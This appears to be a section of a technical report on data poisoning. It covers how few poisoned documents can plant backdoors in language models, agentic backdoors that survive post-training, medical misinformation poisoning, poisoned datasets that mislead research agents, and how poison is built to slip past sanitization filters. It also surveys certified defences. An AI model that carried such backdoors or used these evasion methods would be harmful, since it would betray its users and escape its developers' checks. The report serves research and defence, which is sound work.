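The two sides disagree mainly about how many devices an attacker can get. The experiment that motivated Xie and colleagues' attack had one fake device for every five genuine ones. For a service with a thousand participants, that means 200 fakes, which one person might manage. For Gboard, with a billion devices, it would mean 200 million. Shejwalkar and colleagues had already argued that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it trains anything this way. Breaking into real phones would also be expensive. They put the price at about $25 per device, so buying 0.01 percent of a billion would cost $2.5 million, before paying anyone to keep the attack running.

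Most later papers have not adopted the lower figures. *HYDRA-FL* (2024) assumes that 20 percent of devices are malicious to match earlier work, but concedes that this is "unreasonable in practical FL settings". *XFED* (2026) tests shares from 1 to 30 percent and finds that its attack does more damage as the share rises. Even 1 percent is a hundred times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for doctored updates, so such results apply more to small or poorly guarded services than to a keyboard app with a billion users.

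## Can untargeted poisoning degrade large language models?

An untargeted attack on an image classifier tries to lower its test accuracy. Language models have no single equivalent measure, because an attack might make them produce nonsense, do worse on standard tests, write code that fails, or make more false statements.

These kinds of damage suit different attackers. Users would notice nonsense and stop using the model, which is the aim of an availability attack. False statements in good English do harm only while people still trust the model. Faulty code falls between the two, since some bugs stop a program at once and others surface months later.

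Researchers often measure how well a model handles text by its perplexity. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\Big)$$

A model that gives every token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20. Researchers can measure perplexity on real text, where a low score means that the model predicts real writing well, or on text that a model has written, where a very high score suggests gibberish. The second use misses many failures, because a model gets a low score if it invents a drug interaction in fluent English or repeats the same word forever.

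Test scores alone can also mislead, because a poisoned model can score higher than one trained on clean examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, on 1,000 examples. The original model had answered 95 of 100 easy science questions correctly. It answered 50 correctly after training on clean examples, and 75 after training on a set that included 100 poisoned ones. Scores fell partly because models no longer replied with the letter of an answer, which the test required.

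### What 250 documents did

The claim that 250 documents can poison a language model comes from the main experiment in the same paper. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual number of tokens, so the smallest training set had 6 billion. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

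Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough to noticeably degrade the text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

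The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 percent of the usual training set for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

These models wrote gibberish only after the trigger. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the model to behave normally otherwise, so a general loss of quality would be a flaw in the attack. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 documents make a language model worse in general.

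The researchers tested for a general loss of quality using a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They gave a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters five batches of only poisoned examples, followed by 995 steps of clean training. The batches held about 5,000 examples in total, about twenty times as many as in the main result. On eight standard tests, the poisoned model's scores differed from the original's by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points, so the poisoning had no visible effect on general ability.

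So few documents are enough probably largely because there is no clean text about the trigger. If a phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, the model learns about it only from the poisoned documents, and adding another hundred billion tokens of clean text without the phrase doesn't change that. An attacker who wants to make the model worse at everything has to counteract all of that clean text.

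Even the backdoor may not survive later training. Developers follow pretraining with post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, and Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate attacks that persist through realistic post-training. In their tests, further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Training the model to answer German questions in English almost removed it, but a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against.

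Newer work shows that some backdoors do survive post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1 percent of a 100-billion-token training set, then put the models through several stages of clean post-training. They wanted the finished model, working as an agent, to carry out an action chosen by the attacker when a trigger appeared. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, their 4-billion-parameter model did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts, compared with 10.5 percent for the other kind.

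General ability again stayed the same. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model. The poison totaled about 100 million tokens, but most of it was competent technical writing, which may do a model little harm beyond teaching it the one association.

### Attacks with and without a trigger

Souly and colleagues took their gibberish attack from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (not the group that traced Poison Fountain). That study compared three attacks that need a trigger with one that doesn't, on models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then went through two stages of post-training.

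| Aim of the attack | Trigger needed? | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model write gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of replies |
| Make it repeat its private instructions | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean ones did under a hand-written attack |
| Make it comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in harmful replies |
| Make it favour one product or one false fact | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

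Without the trigger, models poisoned to write gibberish did so no more often than clean models. Zhang and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of this poison and found that 0.001 percent, or a million tokens, still worked after post-training.

The attack meant to produce harmful replies failed. When the trigger was present, the model often wrote incoherent text instead, so an attack intended to be error-specific had an error-generic effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models had too little training to learn such a complicated behaviour.

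The fourth attack comes closest to general damage because it affects anyone who asks about the subject. The poison consisted of conversations in which an assistant always preferred one product to another, such as one brand of printer, or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as which of two rivers is longer. Zhang and colleagues used 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts. For each pair, they used 40 questions as poison and kept ten for testing.

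The attacker still chose the subjects, so in the notation used earlier for subpopulation attacks, $\mathcal{D}_{targ}$ contains only questions about those hundred comparisons. The test questions were new wordings of the same comparisons, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a model that has learned fifty false facts becomes less reliable about other facts. It is also unclear how well the bias lasts, since Graf and colleagues later found that instruction tuning removed most of a similar bias from a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

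Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically supply 0.1 percent of a training set. They reason that carefully timed malicious edits could reach an estimated 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3 percent of their training data, so the edits could supply just under 0.3 percent of that data. The result depends heavily on Wikipedia's share, which is only 0.067 percent in Dolma 3, the newer training set that Graf and colleagues examined. There, the same edits would supply about 0.004 percent, which might be enough for a gibberish backdoor but is far below 0.1 percent.

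### False medical statements

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues put well-written medical misinformation into a model's training data. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation amounting to 0.001 percent of the data increased harmful completions by 4.8 percent when the testers used prompts designed to draw them out. The model's scores on standard language tests did not change.

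The unchanged scores are unsurprising. If five questions in a thousand-question test concern vaccines and the model gets all five wrong, its score falls by at most half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. But a patient who asks about vaccines would get a wrong answer every time. Another review, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, concludes that test scores cannot be the main sign that a medical model is safe.

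This attack also focused on chosen subjects. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* divides medical concepts into those attacked and those kept for comparison, and counts how often each occurs in The Pile, a public collection of training text. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. If clean text protects a model by outnumbering the poison, it should be much easier to plant false claims about a little-known medicine than about high blood pressure. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes exploited rare words in the same way.

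An attacker who wanted a model to make more false statements on every subject would have to supply false text on every subject, including those with millions of accurate pages. None of these experiments tested that. They also didn't train a model on the kind of faulty code that Poison Fountain distributes, so nobody can yet say how much of it a model could be trained on before the code it writes got worse.

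### Mixing in corrupted text

The most direct evidence on overall quality comes from Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with known shares of poison. In one set of experiments the poison was random characters, and in the other it was French translations of English documents. Both kinds came with a trigger, as in the backdoor studies, but Halder and colleagues ignored the trigger when they measured the damage. They looked only at how well the model predicted clean text:

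$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}} - 1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poison's share of all training tokens. If poison raises perplexity from 20 to 21, $\Delta$ is 0.05. Halder and colleagues were interested in overall damage, so they used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies did.

The damage grew with the share of poison, for both kinds of poison, and roughly followed a power law:

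$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

So untargeted damage is possible, and some of it may come from training on less clean text. Each poisoned model trained on the same total number of tokens as the clean model it was compared with, so every poison token replaced a clean one. This could help explain why good French translations, which are neither false nor garbled, made models worse at predicting English web text. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of losing clean text from any harm the poison itself does.

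The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the damage disappears as the poison gets scarcer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 percent of poison raises perplexity on clean text by 2 percent. The rise at two smaller shares would then be:

| Exponent $a$ | Poison at 0.1% | Poison at 0.00016% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.025% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.00000005% |

The last column uses the fraction of Souly and colleagues' largest training set that 250 documents made up. Even with the lowest exponent, a perplexity of 10 would rise only to 10.0025, which no user would notice.

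Halder and colleagues report that the exponent $a$ started near 1 for both small and large models, then fell during training in the smaller ones and rose in the larger ones. At the end of training, $a$ and $C$ were both higher in larger models. A higher $C$ means more damage when there is a lot of poison, and a higher $a$ means that the damage shrinks faster as the amount of poison decreases.

### Why the exponent is a puzzle

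In simple cases the exponent should be exactly 2. Take a model that is a single number $w$, where the clean data are best fitted by $w = 0$, the poison by $w = 1$, and the loss is half the squared distance from the best value. Training on the mixture minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{w^2}{2} + \varepsilon\,\frac{(w-1)^2}{2}$$

The minimum is at $w = \varepsilon$, where the loss on clean data is $\varepsilon^2/2$, so ten times as much poison does a hundred times as much damage. A small amount of poison does almost no damage because the clean loss is nearly flat near its own minimum.

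Halder and colleagues prove that this holds much more generally. If the losses are smooth enough to write as power series, and training reaches a well-defined best point for the clean data, the exponent must be a whole number and is normally 2. Their language models had non-integer exponents, so at least one of these conditions must fail.

Their proposed explanation relies on rare but informative examples. Imagine a learner that limits the influence of extreme examples by cutting them off at some size $\tau$. If the cut-off is low, the learner loses information from unusual clean examples, which causes an error that shrinks as $\tau^{-\beta}$. If it is high, each poisoned example can pull harder, which causes an error of $\varepsilon\tau^{\gamma}$. The best cut-off makes the two errors about equal:

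$$\tau^{-\beta} = \varepsilon\,\tau^{\gamma} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau = \varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}, \qquad \Delta \propto \left(\tau^{-\beta}\right)^2 = \varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

With $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and 0.1 percent poison, the best cut-off is 10 and each error is 0.01, so the damage is on the order of 0.0001. The damage grows as the 4/3 power of the amount of poison, so ten times as much poison does about 22 times as much damage instead of 100 times.

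Nobody applies such a cut-off when training a language model, but Halder and colleagues argue that the length of training has a similar effect. A model learns common, strong patterns early and weak ones late. Longer training lets it learn more of the weak patterns in the clean text, but also gives the poison more time to act on them.

This step assumes that the loss has a simple bowl shape around a late point in training, that the training method rescales its steps in a fixed way, and that training stops at about the point where the two errors balance. It also assumes that a model learns a great many patterns extremely slowly, which Halder and colleagues checked on one model of 168 million parameters. They describe the result as a plausible mechanism and say that several of the assumptions still lack experimental support.

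Some of the exponents may have a more mundane explanation. When the length of training is fixed, the paper's own formula for the damage contains only terms in $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^2$. Over a limited range, the sum of two such terms looks a lot like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2. For example, $\varepsilon + 10\varepsilon^2$ rises from 0.011 to 0.2 as the poison goes from 1 to 10 percent, as much as a power law with an exponent of 1.26 would. Exponents below 1 would need another explanation.

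### When clean data are scarce

Halder and colleagues also solve a simplified model exactly, and the result depends on how much clean data there is about each quantity the model has to learn. The model has $P$ separate quantities to learn and $D$ training examples, each about one randomly chosen quantity. A lower value of the parameter $q$ means that extreme examples are more common.

If every quantity has a great many examples, poison makes up a small fraction of them, and the damage scales as $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$. If each quantity has only a handful of examples, most quantities receive no poison, but a single poisoned example can ruin the estimate of the quantity it hits. The damage then scales as $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$.

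For $q = 2$ the exponents are 1 and 0.5, so cutting the poison a hundredfold reduces the damage a hundredfold when data are plentiful but only tenfold when they are scarce. (For $q$ below about 1.24, when extreme examples are very common, the damage instead falls faster when data are scarce.) Halder and colleagues warn that the power law they measured may therefore not hold at very small shares of poison.

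A real training set contains both situations, with millions of pages about some subjects and only a few about others, which could reconcile the two kinds of result. A trigger phrase is an extreme case of scarce data because it has no clean examples at all, so a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough however large the training set is. General quality depends mostly on common words and well-covered subjects, where the poison has to make up a noticeable share of the text.

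If that is right, untargeted poisoning of language models gets harder as training sets grow, while planting a backdoor does not. To supply 0.1 percent of a trillion-token training set, an attacker would need a billion tokens, or about 600,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. For ten trillion tokens, the attacker would need six million documents. But the largest model in these experiments has 13 billion parameters, and the experiments on general quality only used models up to about a tenth of that size. Applying the comparison to the biggest current models is therefore an extrapolation.

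### An open victim and a chosen message

An attacker can also act without choosing a specific victim or damaging any model. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) consider someone who downloads a public dataset, alters it to support a false conclusion and uploads the altered version to a public repository. The attacker doesn't know which scientists will ask an AI agent to research the subject, or which agent they will use, and waits for some of the agents to find the altered version.

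Gyevnár and colleagues call this "indirect data poisoning", but it doesn't alter the agent's training data. The agent reads the false dataset while it works, as DuckDuckGo's assistant apparently read the story about rabies, so in this report's terms the attack is closer to evasion. The word "denial" in the title is also a little misleading, because the agents keep working normally and only their conclusions are wrong.

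Gyevnár and colleagues tested three agents, running Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. For each subject they made one dataset that contradicted an established finding and another that exaggerated it. They worded the request three ways and ran each combination five times, for a total of 450 runs. None of the requests mentioned a dataset. To avoid spreading false data, they kept the datasets in private repositories and altered the responses that the agents received so that the repositories looked public.

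The agents retrieved the poisoned dataset in 84 percent of runs. In just under 50 percent of all runs, they presented the false finding in the final report without detecting the manipulation or mentioning any caveats. The attack succeeded in 62 percent of runs with the Gemini agent, 55 percent with Claude and 31 percent with the GPT-5.5 agent. Contradicting a finding worked about as often as exaggerating it. The agents flagged the manipulation in only 6 percent of runs, and some questioned the methods behind the genuine dataset while accepting the false one.

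The attacker has chosen the subject and the message, so the attack is indiscriminate only in its choice of victims. This suits someone who wants to create doubt about a scientific result, as tobacco companies once did about smoking and cancer. Such an attacker doesn't care who publishes the false finding, and would benefit more if several unconnected scientists published it than if only one did.

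The success rate applies to agents that search for data in a setting where the false dataset is fairly easy to find. On a real repository, the attacker's upload might rank far below better-known datasets, and Gyevnár and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed such an attack in practice. They also found the attack easy to disrupt. When they told the agents to check a dataset's source, look for odd numbers and compare it with related data, none of 150 runs ended in an undetected false conclusion. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 percent, and an attacker who knew about the checks could try to get around them.

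## Are untargeted attacks easier to detect and rule out than targeted ones?

Broad damage is easier to notice than damage to a single input, because a defender can measure it on examples they already have. Nelson and colleagues saw this difference when they tested one defence against their two attacks on SpamBayes, a dictionary attack that blocks legitimate mail in general and a focused attack that blocks one expected message.

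Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new email before the filter learns from it. The defender draws 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from the mail she already has. She trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new email, then compares their mistakes on the 50. She repeats this five times with fresh samples, and rejects the email if it made the filter clearly worse on average.

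Such a small training set magnifies the effect of one email. Ten spam and ten legitimate emails don't contain most of the words in a new message, so SpamBayes gives those words the neutral score of 0.5 and ignores them. After it trains on one dictionary email, each of those words that is in the dictionary scores 0.75. A dictionary word that had appeared in one legitimate email rises from 0.25 to 0.48, so it no longer counts as evidence that a message is legitimate.

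About 25 of the 50 test emails were legitimate. Training on any dictionary email reduced the number of these that the filter recognized as legitimate by at least 6.8 on average, while none of the 120 ordinary spam emails reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these two figures caught every dictionary email without a false alarm. The test was small enough that a false alarm rate of up to about 2.5 percent could easily have produced the same result, but each false alarm only removes one training example.

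RONI could not distinguish focused emails from ordinary spam. A focused email raises the spam scores of words in a message that hasn't arrived yet, and few of the 50 test emails contain the rarer of those words. A defender who correctly guessed the attacker's target could add similar messages to the test set, such as last year's bids.

Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that leaves the attack emails in the training data. The dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the defender can train a filter on half of her mail and use the other half to choose new thresholds. With the new thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but it classified almost all the spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1 percent of the inbox.

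### What an accuracy check can miss

An untargeted attacker wants errors on ordinary inputs, and a clean validation set is a sample of ordinary inputs. If the attack does much damage, it will lower the measured accuracy. A targeted attacker needs only one error, on an input that the defender probably doesn't have. Even if that input were among 10,000 validation examples, the error would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

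A backdoor is just as hard to detect with clean validation examples because they don't contain the trigger, as *SAGE* (2026) points out. Its method for cleaning training data starts from a small set of examples that someone has verified as clean or poisoned, so the defender must already have found some poisoned examples.

Xu and colleagues write that targeted attacks "leave no footprint at the distribution level". They advise defenders to work out in advance which inputs are easiest to attack, and to protect those. Their main measure, EPA, requires the correct label, which a defender doesn't have for new inputs, so they offer a substitute that counts how often repeated training runs agree on the most common label, correct or not. But both measures use models trained on clean data, and a defender with that much clean data could often use one of those models instead.

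Accuracy checks can also miss untargeted damage. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, its measured accuracy on 200 examples has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a two-point loss could easily be chance. The standard error falls to about 0.7 points with 1,000 examples and 0.2 points with 10,000.

A patient attacker can also stay below the alarm threshold, much as in the "boiling frog" attack on the network detector. Suppose he lowers the model's accuracy by half a point a week, and the operator compares each week's model only with the previous week's. After a year the model has lost 26 points without any week looking unusual. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline would reveal the loss, but the operator may blame it on ordinary changes in the mail, which also lower accuracy over a year.

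All of this assumes the defender has examples she can trust. A person can label 1,000 emails in an afternoon, but few people can judge 1,000 malware samples. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) presents a statistical test that detected even subtle poisoned examples whose labels were correct. The test needs some clean data, but the minimum amount isn't known.

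Language models add another difficulty because they have too many abilities for anyone to test them all. The false medical statements described earlier left scores on standard language tests unchanged. If an attack is untargeted within a subject that the developers don't test, the model's test scores will look as normal as they would after a targeted attack.

### Removing the outliers

A defender who sees accuracy fall knows that something is wrong but not which examples to remove. Many defences therefore filter the training data, discarding examples that look unusual. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) asked in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* how much damage an attacker could still do if all the poisoned examples had to pass such a filter.

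They studied two filters for two-class problems. The sphere filter discards any example too far from the average of its class. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class averages, since that direction matters most for telling the classes apart.

Their bound applies to every attack that could pass the filter, including those nobody has thought of. Let $n$ be the number of clean examples, $\varepsilon n$ the number of poisoned ones and $F$ the set of examples that the filter accepts. For any model $\theta$, define

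$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{tr}} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

The first term is the model's average loss on the clean data $D_{tr}$. The second is what the poison would add if every poisoned example were the worst one that could pass the filter. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss can't be higher than $U(\theta)$ for any $\theta$. Its loss on the clean data alone can't be higher either, because the poison's loss is never negative. The defender can therefore choose whichever $\theta$ gives the lowest bound.

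Suppose a model has an average clean loss of 0.03, the worst example that passes the filter has a loss of 0.1, and there are 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. The bound is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.06. Steinhardt and colleagues used the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every wrong answer, so an average loss of 0.06 means an error rate of at most 6 percent.

The bound is approximate and assumes that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that discarding unusual clean examples barely changes the model. It also requires a convex loss, so it does not apply to neural networks. Since the calculation uses clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for assessing a defence at the design stage.

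With filters that used the true class averages, the bounds limited the error to 7 percent on handwritten 1s and 7s and 10 percent on photographs of dogs and fish, even with poison equal to 30 percent of the clean data. None of the attacks tested raised the error above 4 percent. But on IMDB film reviews, poison equal to 3 percent of the clean data raised the error from 12 to 23 percent. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a reviewer liked the film, which gave the attacker many ways to build harmful reviews that still looked normal.

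In practice, a defender has to estimate the class averages from data that may include poison, so the attacker can shift the filter. Suppose the clean values average 0 and the filter rejects anything more than 3 away from the average. If the attacker adds 30 percent as many values, all at 3.9, the average moves to 0.9 and the added values pass. In more dimensions, the attacker can also tilt the line between the class averages, which helps him far more. With 30 percent poison, this attack raised the error on the handwritten digits from 1 to 40 percent. With 5 percent or less, the digit classifier was still safe.

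### Poison that looks normal

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) built attacks to pass five filters at once. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The other three discarded examples that a first model fitted badly, that didn't follow the main patterns of variation in the data, or that were far from their nearest neighbours. None of the earlier attacks they tested got past these filters.

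Koh and colleagues' attacks exploit one person's control over all the poisoned examples. The nearest-neighbour filter measures how far each example is from its fifth-nearest neighbour. A single strange example fails this test, but if the attacker submits six copies, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so they pass. Koh and colleagues proved that concentrating the poison in this way doesn't weaken the attack, since two distinct points are enough for the best possible attack on the two-class linear models they studied.

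For filters that are harder to shift, they turned the filter's rules into constraints and searched for the most harmful poison that satisfied them. Like gradient canceling, one version starts from a chosen bad model, but this model fits the training data well. Because this "decoy" model also fits the poison, discarding badly fitted examples doesn't remove the poison.

Adding poison equal to 3 percent of the clean data raised a spam classifier's error from 3 to 24 percent and a film review classifier's error from 12 to 29 percent. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, so these figures are close to a worst case. A person who read the poisoned emails might also have found them odd.

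These attacks defeat attempts to remove the poisoned data, but a jump in the error rate from 3 to 24 percent would still be obvious on a clean validation set. A defender who sees the jump can go back to last month's model, but may never find out which emails caused it.

Work since then has mostly confirmed that filters are weak against poison designed to pass them. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* reports that three well-known defences for models that predict numbers failed when the attacker kept the poison close to the clean data. With enough such poison, clean examples can have larger errors than poisoned ones, so a filter that removes the examples with the largest errors removes clean ones. The paper proposes a filter that instead rejects values outside a confidence interval around a model's prediction, without assuming how much poison there is.

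Filters have done no better against targeted poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) hid an influence in text that looked harmless. It survived 11 defences applied to the data, including paraphrasing every example with another model. They say that even a defender who knew exactly how the attacker had added the influence could not filter it out, and suggest that defenders also audit the finished model. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), a targeted attack on malware detectors succeeded 92 percent of the time on average without a defence, and most defences barely reduced that rate.

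### One attack for all inputs, or a new attack for each

A clever enough attacker may get around validation and filtering. To rule out an attack, a defender needs a proof that covers everything the attacker could do, and what the defender has to prove depends on whether the attack is targeted.

Let $A(S)$ contain every training set that the attacker could turn the clean set $S$ into, and let $\ell(S', x, y)$ be 1 if a model trained on $S'$ gets input $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The untargeted risk is the largest average error that one attack can cause:

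$$R_{\text{untargeted}} = \max_{S' \in A(S)} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(S', x, y)\big]$$

For the targeted risk, the attacker sees the input before choosing his poison. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, define it as

$$R_{\text{targeted}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{S' \in A(S)} \ell(S', x, y)\Big]$$

The targeted risk is never smaller than the untargeted risk, because a targeted attacker could use the untargeted attacker's single attack on every input and may have a better one for some inputs.

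Suppose there are three equally likely inputs and the attacker can add one poisoned example. Each possible example makes the model fail on only one input, and the attacker can choose which. An untargeted attacker makes the model wrong on one input in three, so the untargeted risk is 1/3. A targeted attacker learns which input is coming before choosing the example, so the attack always succeeds and the targeted risk is 1.

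The two risks are equal if one attack is the best choice against every input. In the simplified model of SpamBayes, an email containing every word is such an attack.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, compared how many predictions separate attacks and a single attack could change in a bank-records classifier that combines the votes of 20 models. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker fully controls any model whose training data he alters. Of 10,000 test predictions, 401 could be changed by adding one record chosen for that prediction, but no single record could change more than 282 of them. With four records, the figures were 4,222 and 4,032. The more records the attacker adds, the closer a single attack can come to changing every prediction that separate attacks could change.

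A proof that the targeted risk is low also covers untargeted attackers with the same amount of poison, but a proof about average error doesn't protect any particular input. For example, Steinhardt and colleagues' 7 percent bound on average error for handwritten digits still allows an attacker to choose which digits are misclassified.

### Splitting the data and voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) shows how to give a separate guarantee for each input. The developer divides the training data into $k$ parts, trains a classifier on each part, and lets the classifiers vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based on that example alone, so adding or deleting one example doesn't move the others and can change at most one vote.

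If class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes and the runner-up has $n_{c'}$, the answer cannot change until the attacker has added or removed more than

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - n_{c'}}{2} \right\rfloor$$

examples, if $c$ wins ties. Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a photograph, with 30 for "cat" and 12 for "dog". Each poisoned example can at best turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote. After nine of them the vote is 21 to 21, so the tenth is the first that could change the answer. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may go into a different part.

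The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker made the poison or whether it looks normal, but it holds only when there are few poisoned examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool a clean model by itself. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* reports that voting was among the defences that did not consistently stop its attack, but that test used five classifiers, which can guarantee an answer against at most two poisoned examples.

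Using more classifiers lets the vote tolerate more poison, but leaves each classifier less data to learn from. The last column below shows how many images could be added or deleted in Levine and Feizi's experiments with the vote still certain to be right for half of the test images.

| Images | Classifiers | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
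| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

With 3,000 classifiers, each learned from only about 20 images of digits and was right half the time, yet their vote was right 93 percent of the time. Photographs are harder to learn from so few examples, and increasing the number of classifiers from 50 to 250 made the vote less accurate and less robust, because the winning class no longer had much of a lead.

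Accuracy recovers if the attacker can change labels but not images, because every classifier can then learn from all the images and use only its own share of the labels. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 classifiers trained this way were 89.0 percent accurate and tolerated 392 false labels for half of the test images.

### How much poison any learner can stand

Voting may be an inefficient defence, or the problem itself may be inherently hard. Gao and colleagues proved that a learner can resist targeted poisoning if the attacker's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the data set grows. But if that share stays constant, the attacker can raise the targeted risk to 1 on some problems.

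The voting scheme helps to explain why. To outvote the attacker, a developer must split the data into more than twice as many parts as there are poisoned examples. If the attacker always adds 1 percent as many examples as there are clean ones, each part has at most about 50 examples, however much data the developer collects, so the individual classifiers never improve. If the attacker can add only 1,000 examples to a million clean ones, and 10,000 to a hundred million, the parts can grow from about 500 examples to 5,000.

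In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) worked out the lowest achievable error when a targeted attacker can replace a fixed share $\eta$ of the data. If some function in the family is always right, that error is proportional to $d\eta$. Here $d$ is the family's VC dimension, which measures its flexibility by the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way. Under untargeted poisoning, the lowest achievable error in the results described earlier was at most $2\eta$, however flexible the family.

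Suppose a spam filter needs a separate rule for each of 100 rare kinds of message, each making up just under 0.2 percent of the mail, and an attacker can relabel 0.1 percent of the training emails. The attacker can then mislabel a little over half of any one kind, so a filter that trusts the majority gets that kind wrong. An untargeted attacker can make the filter misclassify one kind, or about 0.2 percent of the mail. A targeted attacker who knows which message is coming can corrupt whichever kind it belongs to, so nearly 20 percent of the mail is at risk.

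A targeted attacker can do more damage when no function in the family is always right. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for any learner that doesn't use randomness, there are problems on which the attacker can raise the learner's error to at least twice the lowest error that the family could achieve without an attack.

In tests on real data, Gao and colleagues found that more accurate models, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. They suggest that such models fit their training data closely, so a few examples can sway a particular prediction. Two common ways of discouraging a close fit didn't reduce this vulnerability.

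Voting may be close to the best defence available. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to get an input right, the number of poisoned examples that a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate is proportional to $N/n$. If this is true, voting is optimal up to a constant factor when the individual classifiers learn as efficiently as possible. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general.

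Other researchers try to certify a model without splitting its data. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) reports that, even for linear classifiers, finding the smallest amount of poison that would flip one prediction is NP-complete. A fast exact method is therefore unlikely to exist, and the paper gives upper and lower bounds on that amount instead. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds how far poison can move a model during training, and suggests combining this with voting. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) certifies ordinary training exactly, but the method requires so much computation that it will probably be limited to small models.

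### Unchanged or correct

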